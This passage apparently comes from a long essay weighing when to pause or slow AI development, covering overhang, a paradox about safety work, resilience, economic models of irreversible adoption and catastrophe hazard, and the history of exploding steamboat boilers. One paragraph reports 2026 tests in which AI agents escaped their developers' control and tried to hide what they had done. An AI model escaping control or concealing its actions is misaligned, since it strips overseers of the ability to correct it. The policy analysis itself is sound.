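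People can learn from failures that do little harm only if they notice them and trace their causes. Later failures must also resemble the earlier ones closely enough for the repairs to work. Nielsen's "safety loop" breaks down when harm is slow or diffuse. It can also break down after a sudden increase in capability, because experience with a weak system may teach people little about a strong one.

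### Overhang

Another argument is that waiting can make a technology arrive more abruptly. If some ingredients of a capability keep improving while people are not allowed to combine them, unused potential builds up, which AI researchers call an "overhang".

Suppose the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, and governments freeze the size of the largest AI training run for six years. When the freeze ends, a developer with the same budget can immediately use eight times as much computing power. Without the freeze, developers would have reached the same level in three doublings, with two years after each to see what had changed. The freeze prevents them from building the intermediate systems, in which they might have seen early signs of trouble.

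The system that arrives after the freeze is no more powerful than the one that would have existed by then anyway, so the freeze provides more time but makes the jump in capability larger. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what researchers do in the six years and how much the intermediate systems would have taught them. Governments could avoid part of the jump by raising the limit in stages or by also slowing the supply of advanced chips. Chip-makers might also improve their products more slowly if AI companies were buying fewer of them.

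Kapoor and Narayanan make a related argument about nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI. They estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. If society relies on restrictions and neglects its other defences, they argue, a single breakthrough that makes models cheap to train could do much more damage "when the dam eventually breaks". In this case society's unpreparedness builds up, and the remedy is to strengthen defences while the restrictions hold. They allow that testing models before release could give defenders some extra time.

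### Lost benefits and less careful rivals

Delaying a life-saving technology lets people die whom it would have saved, as the comparison with Trefethen's medical technologies showed. Delay can also hold back technologies that protect people. The US government tried to restrict encryption software, arguing that criminals would use it to hide from the police. It imposed export controls, proposed that software include a secret entrance for the authorities, and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption. People who disagree about AI can agree that holding back a technology can do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think a public backlash severely limited what nuclear power could achieve, and the AI Futures Project, which is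 far more worried about AI than they are, also regrets that countries undermined nuclear power.

Another reason to build first is the fear that careless developers will take the lead if careful ones wait. But a lead is useful for safety only if the developer pauses to study its system. A company twelve months ahead, for example, can do so for nearly a year and still release first. The fear can also produce the race that developers are worried about. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, observes that many people at AI companies believe they must reach superintelligence first to prevent a catastrophe, which gives even those who care about safety a reason to hurry.

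A government's incentive to race depends partly on where the harm from accidents would fall. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. An accident at a power station mostly hurts the country that built it, so a government gains little by being careless. They expect the same of accidents with ordinary uses of AI, but exclude military uses. A government that believed it could gain a decisive advantage over its rivals would have more reason to accept the risk of an accident.

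### Safety work that postpones failure

If small early failures are valuable, preventing them might be a mistake. Three philosophers, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, develop this into an argument against safety work itself. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not stop her from falling eventually, but it will let her climb higher first, so a kind onlooker should refuse. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

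1. A safety failure will certainly happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that AI is expected to reach before it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make the world worse.

The paper defines a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. It presents the argument as a puzzle with an implausible conclusion and asks readers to say which premise is wrong. It excludes many ordinary precautions, such as sterilising a scalpel, which doesn't make later scalpels more dangerous.

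The third premise has some support in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't share the conclusion, say that training models to avoid harmful or biased outputs was instrumental in turning the models into commercial products. A safer product attracts customers and investment, and that money funds a more powerful one.

The first premise is much more doubtful. If a safety measure might prevent failure, the comparison changes. Suppose that without the measure AI is certain to cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people, after which everybody stops. With it, there is some chance of a later and larger disaster. If the later disaster would kill a million people, the measure reduces expected deaths as long as that chance is below 1%. If it would kill all eight billion people, the chance must be below about one in 800,000. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety work can make the chance that low,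 because it depends on fallible programmers and regulators, gets harder as it approaches perfection, and could fail fatally in even a brief lapse once AI is powerful enough.

That calculation favours them because it assumes that everybody stops after the first disaster. Unlike the climber, whose climb ends when she falls, developers may resume work a year later. Let *D* be the number of deaths in the later disaster, *p* the chance of it with the safety measure, and *q* the chance without the measure but after people have learned from the first disaster. Expected deaths are *pD* with the measure and 10,000 + *qD* without it. Refusing the measure is better only if (*p* − *q*)*D* is more than 10,000, so the first disaster must reduce the later risk by more than the safety measure would. Cappelen and colleagues themselves give reason to doubt that it would, because they argue that human and organisational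 limits slow learning after a failure.

They consider a version of this objection in which a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If the village is saved, the first successful attack kills fifteen times as many people, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000, so saving it is clearly right. They reply that later AI disasters are less certain than the attacks in the example, and that losing the village might prompt the town to protect itself. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on people learning quickly from disasters.

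The argument also gives little support to building capability first as a general policy. It is directed at safety work that helps developers keep advancing capabilities. It doesn't apply to persuading developers to wait until they can limit the harm from a failure, and Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on certain AI research among the policies their argument might support. They also accept that some measures both prevent failures and soften them, like handles fixed to a rock face that a climber can grab as she falls.

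### Resilience and slow diffusion

The most developed case for learning from use is Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay. They think AI will transform the economy over decades, because a new method has no broad effect until companies turn it into products and people reorganise their work around them. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned them around production lines. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, because each round of road testing could be only somewhat more ambitious than the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to require that AI systems work reliably on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones, and so to find many faults while the stakes are low.

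Their policy for this period is resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and recover from it. They argue that AI's risks are too difficult to establish before deployment, and that attempts to make a model impossible to misuse will fail because harm depends on context. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will go to a customer or a fraud victim. They would therefore put the main defences where attacks arrive, for example in email filters and web browsers. Against biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

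Narayanan and Kapoor propose a more cautious policy than building and seeing what happens. They want governments to fund research on risks, require companies to report failures, and prepare defences before harm occurs. They would have countermeasures developed early, before the technology is fully understood.

Critics doubt that diffusion will be slow enough. The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, even if hospitals are cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their institutions having decided to adopt it. It expects AI companies to be among the fastest adopters, using AI to speed up their own research. Misuse can also happen before a technology diffuses widely. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2026 that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology.

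Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revised more of their position in September, after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their developers' control during tests. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they wrote that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This weakens the original argument considerably, because slow public adoption offers no protection against a system that causes harm before its release. They still count the incidents as evidence for gradual change, because the behaviour was discovered while the agents were far from able to do serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

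Gradual change would not be enough if the first serious error were irreversible. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that "it could only take one case." Resilience helps a society whose institutions still work after an accident, but it offers much less against an engineered pandemic that kills a large part of the population, or an AI system that people can no longer switch off. The AI Futures Project adds that waiting for firm evidence can be a mistake. In early 2020 many people dismissed a global Covid pandemic as speculative, and by the time it was certain, the best chance to prepare had passed.

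Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework has limits. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they and several of their critics agreed that wider use of AI helps people learn about its risks. They also agreed that Narayanan and Kapoor's view would have failed if AI that can do virtually everything people can do arrived within a decade. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defends the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as AI that rapidly improves itself.

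Most of the measures they recommend, including early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would be useful even then. But they acknowledge that others, such as encouraging competition through openly released models, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course. That will work only if a warning comes before an irreversible error and while the models are still few enough to withdraw.

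## Formal models of when to learn and when to build

Economists have long studied choices in which people can wait for better information but cannot undo a mistake. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed whether to develop a natural area, for example by flooding a valley for a reservoir. A government that waits can still build the reservoir later, but it cannot restore the valley once it is flooded. They showed that if people expect to learn more about the consequences, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. A planner who compares only the average benefits and costs omits that value and will build too readily, even if the planner doesn't mind taking risks.

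### A two-period example

Suppose a new technology brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 30% chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does damage worth 30 in each period. Its expected value is 10 − (0.3 × 30) = 1 per period. If nobody can remove it once it is in use, building it now is worth an expected 2.

Now suppose the builder waits one period, and research meanwhile reveals whether the technology is harmful. The builder then builds only in the 70% of cases where it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. By waiting, the builder gives up an average gain of 1 in the first period and avoids a 30% chance of losing 20 in the second.

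The advantage of waiting depends on both assumptions. If the builder could withdraw a harmful technology after the first period, building now would be worth 1 + 7 = 8, which is more than waiting. If waiting brought no information, it would be worth only 1. Imperfect research can still justify waiting. If research has a probability *λ* of revealing any harm, waiting is worth 1 + 6*λ*, which is more than building now if *λ* is greater than 1/6.

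### Why adoption should be gradual

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) extend this reasoning to a technology that can spread through the whole economy, such as AI. In their model, each sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. In a disaster, the damage in each sector is proportional to the technology's quality, and some sectors cannot switch back.

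People learn just by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come. In the paper's numerical example, the estimated chance that a disaster will ever come starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. The estimate falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

A sector should switch to the new technology when the immediate gain exceeds *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*, where *μ* is the current estimated probability that a disaster will ever happen, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, *η* is the chance that the sector could not then switch back, and *L* is the discounted loss from being stuck. Sectors where the technology can do little damage should switch first. Others should follow as *μ* falls and the technology improves, so the best path is gradual. Under conditions that Acemoglu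 and Lensman consider reasonable, adoption should also start slowly and speed up later.

More surprisingly, they find that faster improvement in a technology may justify adopting it more slowly. In their example, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 when it grows at 3.8%. One reason is that a better technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The other is that fast growth makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay loses little by comparison.

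The size of this effect depends heavily on the chosen numbers. The example discounts the future at 4% a year, and a growth rate of 3.8% almost cancels the discount. For a sector where the damage is five times output, the loss from being stuck at the start is worth about 336 years of current output at the lower growth rate and 2,050 at the higher one. Faster growth also makes adoption start earlier, even though it finishes later. By the same formula, the first sectors should switch after about 9 years with the faster technology and 18 with the slower one.

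Private firms will usually adopt the technology too soon, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. They show that a government can improve on the unregulated outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

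### Learning that requires use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same speed whether or not anybody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing. Under learning by doing, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology, so nobody learns anything if nobody adopts it.

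In the two-period example above, this assumption removes most of the reason to wait. Adopting nothing in the first period is worth 1, and irreversible adoption everywhere is worth 2. The best choice is to adopt the technology in about 58% of the economy, which is worth 3.04. That gives a reasonable chance of exposing the harm, while the other 42% of the economy can still avoid it. Lab research would need at least a 34% chance of finding the harm for waiting completely to be better than this partial adoption.

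When adoption is irreversible, learning by doing leads an optimist, who would otherwise adopt the technology everywhere, to adopt it in only part of the economy, but it may lead a pessimist to adopt more. If the chance of harm in the example rises to 35%, the technology loses 0.5 per period on average, and someone who couldn't learn would reject it. With learning, however, adopting it in 46% of the economy is worth about 1, because good news in the first period would justify using it everywhere in the second.

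If adoption is reversible, Gans finds that learning by doing always favours faster adoption. In the example, trying the technology everywhere is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below one in two, compared with one in three without learning. He also finds that countermeasures can weaken the case for faster adoption, because people who can limit the damage anyway gain less from discovering it early.

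Which kind of learning is more realistic depends on the technology. Gans thinks laboratory testing works when laboratory conditions resemble those in use, as with drugs and building materials. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology, as students might when AI can write their essays. His model always has a second period, so it leaves out a first failure from which nobody can recover.

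### The value of a month of learning

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models such a failure in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The model covers a period of rapid progress, from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that surpasses top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. Safety knowledge, *S*, starts at 0 and grows with research. The chance of catastrophe per month, if none has happened yet, is:

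hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × the pace of *F*] × *e*^(−*S*)

The first term, *h*(*F*), is the state hazard from having a model of capability *F* in the world for a month. The second is the step hazard from advancing to a stronger model, where *k*(*F*) is the danger per unit of capability gained. Safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both hazards in the same proportion, and adding about 0.69 to *S* halves them.

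Slower development does not change the total step hazard, but it prolongs exposure to the state hazard. It therefore lowers the total hazard only if it brings enough protection to outweigh the extra exposure.

To find the value of a month's delay, suppose the lab briefly stops advancing to do safety research, then resumes its original path. Let *w* be the monthly hazard while paused, *m* the safety knowledge gained per month, and *A* the total remaining hazard.

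1. While the lab stands still, the step hazard stops, but the existing model remains dangerous. The pause therefore adds about *w* per month.
2. The new knowledge multiplies all later hazard by *e*^(−*m*), which is close to 1 − *m* when *m* is small. It therefore removes about *mA*.
3. The net saving per month is *mA* − *w*, and the pause reduces the chance of catastrophe if this is positive.

In Gan's scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A total hazard *H* gives a probability of 1 − *e*^(−*H*), so a 75% chance corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. All of that hazard lies ahead at the start, so *A* = 1.386. With *m* = 0.086 and *w* = 0.00235, the first month of delay saves 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235 = 0.117.

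A 12-month pause reduces the hazard by less than 12 times as much as a one-month pause, because each month of research reduces a hazard that earlier months have already lowered. After a year, the extra knowledge has cut the hazard ahead from 1.386 to 0.493, a factor of 0.356. Waiting adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511, which corresponds to a 40% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

This fall from 75% to 40% is an input to the model. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, which expected the lower one if outside assessors capped each company's risk. Gan represented that policy as a 12-month pause and chose *m* so that the pause would lower the risk to 40%. Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. If *m* were half as large and the full-speed risk were still 75%, the same pause would lower the risk only to about 57%.

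The conclusion that an early pause helps is much less sensitive to *m*. At the start, *mA* exceeds *w* as long as a month of research removes more than about 0.17% of later hazard, one fiftieth of the fitted value. But the conclusion also depends on the judgment that the first models in the scenario are fairly safe and most of the danger comes later. At full speed, three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months. By month 15.9, the current model is so dangerous, and so little hazard remains ahead, that another month of research at the usual rate would do more harm than good.

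Gan notes that other forecasters give figures lower than 75%, with medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. If every hazard in the model were lower by the same factor, *A* and *w* would fall together and *mA* − *w* would keep the same sign, so the pause would still lower the risk. The 12-month pause would reduce a full-speed risk of 10% to about 4%. People who disagree about the level of risk could agree that a pause would lower it, although they might disagree about whether the reduction was worth a year's delay.

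### Pausing early or late

A pause at the start comes before most of the danger, but researchers may learn more from later models, and what they learn from early ones may become obsolete. Gan compares start dates for a 12-month pause in which the lab also moves its computing power for capability research into safety research. Safety knowledge then grows 2.16 times as fast as usual, so this pause reduces risk more than the one in the previous example.

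| Safety research at the end of the period, compared with the start | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to pause | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally productive | 100% | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as productive | 100% | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Equally productive | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
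| Three times as productive | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Learning first is best when knowledge lasts, even if research productivity triples, because a later pause gives no protection against the hazard that comes before it. Waiting until month 9.2 is better only if research productivity triples and half of the early knowledge is lost, and even then the gain over an immediate pause is only about 3 percentage points. In this scenario, choosing exactly the right month matters much less than pausing at all.

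Gan also describes a case in which a pause lowers the risk even though researchers learn nothing from it. The lab's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the lab later spends less time at each dangerous level. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, but a continuous slowdown raises it by 5.4 points if researchers learn nothing.

The first of these results, which counts against the worry about overhang, depends on step hazard being proportional to speed. If doubling the speed more than doubled the hazard, catching up after a pause could increase the risk.

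### Limits on both risk and delay

A regulator may want to cap the monthly hazard and also limit the delay, for fear that a rival will take the lead, but these goals can conflict. In Gan's scenario, the final model without any safety knowledge has a state hazard about 57 times the permitted level. Reducing the hazard to the permitted level requires *S* to reach the natural logarithm of 57, or about 4.05.

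If the lab put all its computing power into safety research, *S* would grow by about 0.236 a month and take 17.2 months to reach 4.05. The deadline allows 30 months, which is the 18 months at full speed plus a 12-month delay. If the productivity of safety research is less than 0.57 times Gan's fitted value, no plan can keep both promises.

One plan works if research is at least 0.69 times as productive. The lab spends its first year entirely on safety and then repeats the full-speed path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so it can develop capability as fast as before with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and continue safety research with the rest. At 0.69, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. The plan also leaves customers without service for 30 months. Gan has neither found a plan that works between 0.57 and 0.69 nor proved that none exists.

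The delay limit is a crude substitute for a rival that makes its own decisions. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that is six months behind. If the leader stops alone, the follower catches up in 12 months. If both agree to stop, their computing power may keep growing, and each could use it for a faster secret advance. After two years of a joint pause, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up. Each country would have less time to detect cheating and respond, so monitoring would have to improve. In one example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring cost after 18.9 months. Joint safety research with verification extends this to 25.5 months, because each side gains more from cooperating.

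### How long to wait for superintelligence

In Gan's main model, waiting exposes the world to some risk of catastrophe and deprives customers of some services. Bostrom also counts the people who die of ordinary causes during the delay. He assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left, which gives a yearly chance of death of 2.5%. In his model, medicine would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years after a successful launch of superintelligence, but the launch might also kill everyone. Each year of safety work lowers that probability.

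Let *p* be the risk of an immediate launch and *r* the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. Write *d*₀ for yearly mortality today (1/40) and *d*₁ for mortality afterwards (1/1,400). The wait that gives living people the longest expected lives is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*d*₀ + *r*) / (*d*₀ − *d*₁)]

If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch at once. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if *p* is greater than (*d*₀ − *d*₁)/(*d*₀ + *r*). When safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, the initial risk must be above about 69%. The threshold falls to 19% if safety work removes 10% a year, and to about 3% if it removes half.

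The best wait is longest when safety improves at an intermediate rate. With an initial risk of 50%, it is zero if safety improves by 1% a year, 9.4 years at 10%, 3.9 years at 50% and 1.7 years at 90%. If progress is very slow, waiting adds too little safety to make up for the deaths during the delay, and if it is very fast, further delay soon becomes unnecessary.

When safety progress is slow, the best wait before launch also depends heavily on how people value the future. With an initial risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the best choice in Bostrom's simplest model is to launch immediately. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the best wait becomes 29.1 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the wait falls back to zero, and adding a moderate dislike of gambling with one's life raises it to 4.4 years. When progress is 50% a year, the best wait is between 3.2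 and 3.9 years under all four sets of assumptions. The case for a delay of a few years therefore depends much less on these assumptions if safety research is productive.

Bostrom expects safety research to become more productive once researchers have the finished system, because they can change it while gradually increasing its capabilities and use it to help with the research. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall".

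In one of Bostrom's scenarios, safety improves by 5% a year for the five years before the system is ready. It then improves at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the following year. Those 16 months cut the risk almost in half, while 16 months at the earlier rate would cut it by less than 7%. With an initial risk of 50%, the best policy is to build the system at once if possible, then pause for 1.3 years before launching it. Bostrom gives plausible reasons for this difference in rates but no measurements. He also leaves out future generations, and someone who cared equally about them would consider extinction a far greater loss and accept longer delays.

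Using test results to decide when to launch can work better than fixing the date in advance. Bostrom models tests that dangerous systems usually fail and fairly safe ones usually pass. The best policy is to launch sooner after repeated passes and later after repeated failures. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait by about two years and raises the risk by 1.5 percentage points, but people are still better off overall. These benefits depend on whether the people in charge let failed tests delay the launch.

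Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse to pause later when it would help more. An exemption for national security could push development into military programmes, which have more destructive aims and less public oversight. Companies might spend their time on paperwork that does nothing for safety, or development might move to less scrupulous countries. A temporary pause could also become permanent. He prefers that a leading developer use part of its lead to pause, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But such a pause can last only as long as the lead, which he currently puts at a few months.

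### Why standing still can be dangerous

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a world that already has dangerous technologies, so refusing a new one doesn't remove all the risk, as it would in a model where the existing world is perfectly safe. If technology stops advancing and the yearly risk of catastrophe stays constant at any level above zero, catastrophe becomes certain in the long run. At 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is about 63% after 1,000 years and over 99% after 5,000.

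Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the yearly risk of catastrophe eventually falls towards zero. If later technology makes that possible, faster progress shortens the dangerous period before then. Suppose a dangerous stage lasts 100 years, with a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year. The total risk is about 18%, but at double speed the stage lasts 50 years and the total falls below 10%. Faster progress may make the yearly risk rise sooner, so it could look dangerous to people at the time even though it lowers the total.

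Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect the hazard to fall. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they are willing to spend more on safety. The hazard may therefore rise at first and fall later. In a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman criticized the 2020 version for treating policy on existential risk as a single decision by the whole world. In reality, a government may tolerate a danger because most of the harm would fall on others.

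The argument also applies mainly to state risk. If each new technology carries a fixed step risk, developing the same technologies sooner does not change the total, and stopping can lower it by avoiding the most dangerous ones. If running many experiments at once is disproportionately dangerous, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster growth increases the step risk. There is then a best speed, above which the extra step risk outweighs the reduction in state risk. In the abstract of the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

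Their result applies when all technology speeds up, and can fail when only some of it does. In their example, the danger from technology grows over time while protective policies improve on a separate timetable. If the danger grows in proportion to (1 + *t*)^0.5 and protection divides it by (1 + *t*)², the total hazard is finite and humanity may survive. If the danger instead grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5 and protection improves no faster than before, the total hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Growth in general can therefore help humanity survive even if a particular technology arrives too early.

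### The quantities in dispute

The models differ most in how quickly safety work reduces risk. Gan's fitted rate is equivalent to removing about 64% of the remaining hazard each year. In Bostrom's simplest formula, with an initial risk of 75%, that rate justifies a wait of 3.4 years, after which the risk is about 2%. If safety work removes only 1% a year, the formula gives a wait of about eight years, and the risk at launch is still 69%.

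They also differ on how much people can learn about a technology before it exists or comes into use. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning doesn't depend on use, while in Gans's learning by doing, people learn only through use. Bostrom's position is in between: researchers learn slowly from precursors and much faster from the finished system, even before it is released. Gan's comparison of early and late pauses adds the question of how long early knowledge stays useful.

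A third quantity is the yearly risk of standing still. Gan's figure at the start of the scenario is equivalent to a hazard of about 2.8% a year, close to Bostrom's 2.5%, but the two describe different losses. Gan's is a judgment of the chance that existing AI causes a catastrophe, while Bostrom's is the chance, based on population statistics, that an average living person dies of ordinary causes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner need only a hazard above zero to show that permanent stagnation is fatal. But a very small hazard gives little reason to avoid a pause of a few years, which would add only a few years' exposure.

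The last difference between the models is how much of a mistake people can reverse. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, each sector has a 50% chance of being able to switch back after a disaster. Gans treats complete reversibility and complete irreversibility as separate cases. In the other models, catastrophes are permanent.

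## Steam boilers, ammonium nitrate and vaccination came before their science

Formal models depend on an assumption about how quickly learning reduces risk. The histories of steam boilers, ammonium nitrate and smallpox vaccine can provide some measurements of this, because people used all three for decades before anyone could explain important parts of how they worked. The questions for each are what people could do, what they did not know, what harm followed and what reduced it.

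### Steam engines and the theory of heat

Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, Thomas Newcomen had a more practical pumping engine working by 1712, and James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Thermodynamics, the science of how heat and work are related, came much later. Sadi Carnot published the first general analysis of how much work an engine could get from heat in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson gave the theory roughly its modern form in 1850 and 1851. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) describes engine design and the theory of heat as advancing separately from the early 1800s until the 1850s.

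LeCun was therefore right that the steam engine preceded thermodynamics. A common reply is that Watt depended on an earlier science of heat, the work of the Glasgow chemist Joseph Black. In Newcomen's engine, a jet of cold water condensed the steam in a cylinder, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston into the resulting partial vacuum. The water also chilled the cylinder, so much of the next charge of steam went into reheating it. Watt's main improvement was to condense the steam in a separate vessel and keep the cylinder hot.

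A few years earlier, Black had discovered latent heat, the heat that water absorbs when it boils without getting any hotter. Turning boiling water into steam takes more than five times as much heat as warming the same water from freezing to boiling. Watt noticed the effect in his own experiments, and Black explained it to him. Watt later wrote that the theory had not suggested his improvements, but that Black's knowledge and careful way of experimenting had helped him a great deal. It is plausible that the theory did not suggest them, because anyone could see that cooling and reheating a cylinder wasted heat, even without knowing about latent heat.

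The encyclopedia article *Steam engine* also describes most of Watt's improvements as mechanical. It credits later thermodynamics with helping engineers develop modern high-pressure boilers and turbines, so the theory eventually made steam more powerful as well as better understood. But engineers could not use thermodynamics to predict when a boiler plate would tear. Protecting steamboat passengers required knowledge of hot iron, rivets and water levels.

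### Exploding steamboats

Steamboats on the Mississippi and the other western rivers of the United States used high-pressure engines, which suited a region with plenty of fuel but little capital or skilled labour. Builders made the boilers from wrought-iron plates about a quarter of an inch thick. The men in charge of them sometimes had only three months' training.

People disagreed about why boilers burst. Some thought overheated water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded, and others blamed electricity. But people knew from experience that boilers tended to explode when the water was low.

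The best-known history of what followed is "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power", a 1966 article by the historian John G. Burke. In his account, an unregulated system was failing, and public outcry and scientific advice eventually pushed a reluctant Congress into effective regulation. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, tested the claim that the system was failing by comparing explosions on the western rivers with the distance that passengers and crew travelled. Their annual figures, added up over eight-year periods, give these totals:

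| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Billions of person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1829–1836 | 49 | about 450 | 2.1 | 217 |
| 1837–1844 | 74 | 777 | 6.0 | 130 |
| 1845–1852 | 103 | 1,191 | 12.0 | 99 |
| 1853–1860 | 47 | 578 | 20.8 | 28 |

Before 1852, deaths rose from each period to the next even as travel became safer, because traffic grew faster than the risk per mile fell. A letter writer in Scientific American recalled that disasters had been "constantly on the increase" before Congress acted. That was true of the total, which newspapers reported, but the risk to a passenger making the same journey had fallen by more than half.

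The death counts are uncertain. The entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* attributes more than 700 deaths to seven explosions in the eight months before that law, while the figures of Langlois and colleagues imply 238 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852. The two sources cover different waters and may also differ in which deaths they attribute to explosions.

### Experiments on boilers

In 1830 a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* killed about sixty people at Memphis. The US Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for craftsmen and scientists, to find out why boilers exploded. Historians generally consider this the first federal grant for scientific research.

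Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes how the investigators injected water into an overheated boiler and found that the pressure fell, and that it fell further when they added more. This contradicted many engineers' belief that cold water striking red-hot iron turned to steam so violently that it burst the boiler. The investigators also burst boilers in a quarry by raising the pressure gradually, which disproved the belief that only a sudden rise was dangerous. A second group measured how heat affected the strength of iron and copper. In their reports of 1836 and 1837, the investigators recommended inspections, minimum standards for equipment and staff, and penalties for breaking the rules.

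These experiments tested particular failures and needed no general theory of heat. They did require working boilers, as supporters of building first would expect, but small ones in a quarry were enough. The same method could have been used before hundreds of passengers had died.

However, for over a decade few people on the rivers learned of the results. Langlois and colleagues note that the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its boiler report, and confusion about the causes continued for years. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from it.

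### The laws of 1838 and 1852

Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed at least 150 people. The law required boiler inspections but set no criteria for them. The inspectors' only pay for the work was five dollars per inspection, which came from the owners.

Deaths per billion person-miles then fell from 475 in 1838 to 105 in 1839 and 59 in 1840. But when Langlois and colleagues allowed for the longer trend, they found no significant effect from the 1838 Act. Congress tended to act after an unusually bad year, so a more ordinary year was likely to follow with or without a new law.

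The 1852 Act created a federal inspection service with power to order repairs and license engineers. Once a year, inspectors had to give each passenger boat's boilers a hydrostatic test, which meant filling them with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working level. Water stores much less energy under pressure than steam does, so a weak boiler is likely to leak or split without a violent explosion. The test can expose a weak boiler even if nobody knows why it is weak, but it cannot stop a crew from later letting the water run low.

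Langlois and colleagues estimate that explosions per mile were about 65% lower after the 1852 Act than they would otherwise have been, after allowing for the existing trend, the age of the fleet and crowding. From the earlier trend, they project about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with the 47 that occurred. The gap was widest in 1853, when 22 explosions were expected and 5 occurred. By 1860 it had shrunk, with 10 expected and 6 occurring. The Act may therefore have brought forward some improvements that would have come anyway.

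Other changes make the Act's effect harder to isolate. Just before 1852, many boats adopted the "doctor pump", which kept feeding water to the boiler while the boat was stopped. Earlier pumps ran off the main engine, so the water could fall dangerously low at a landing. Glass water gauges and stronger boiler ends became common at about the same time. Craftsmen and mechanics developed most such improvements through practice.

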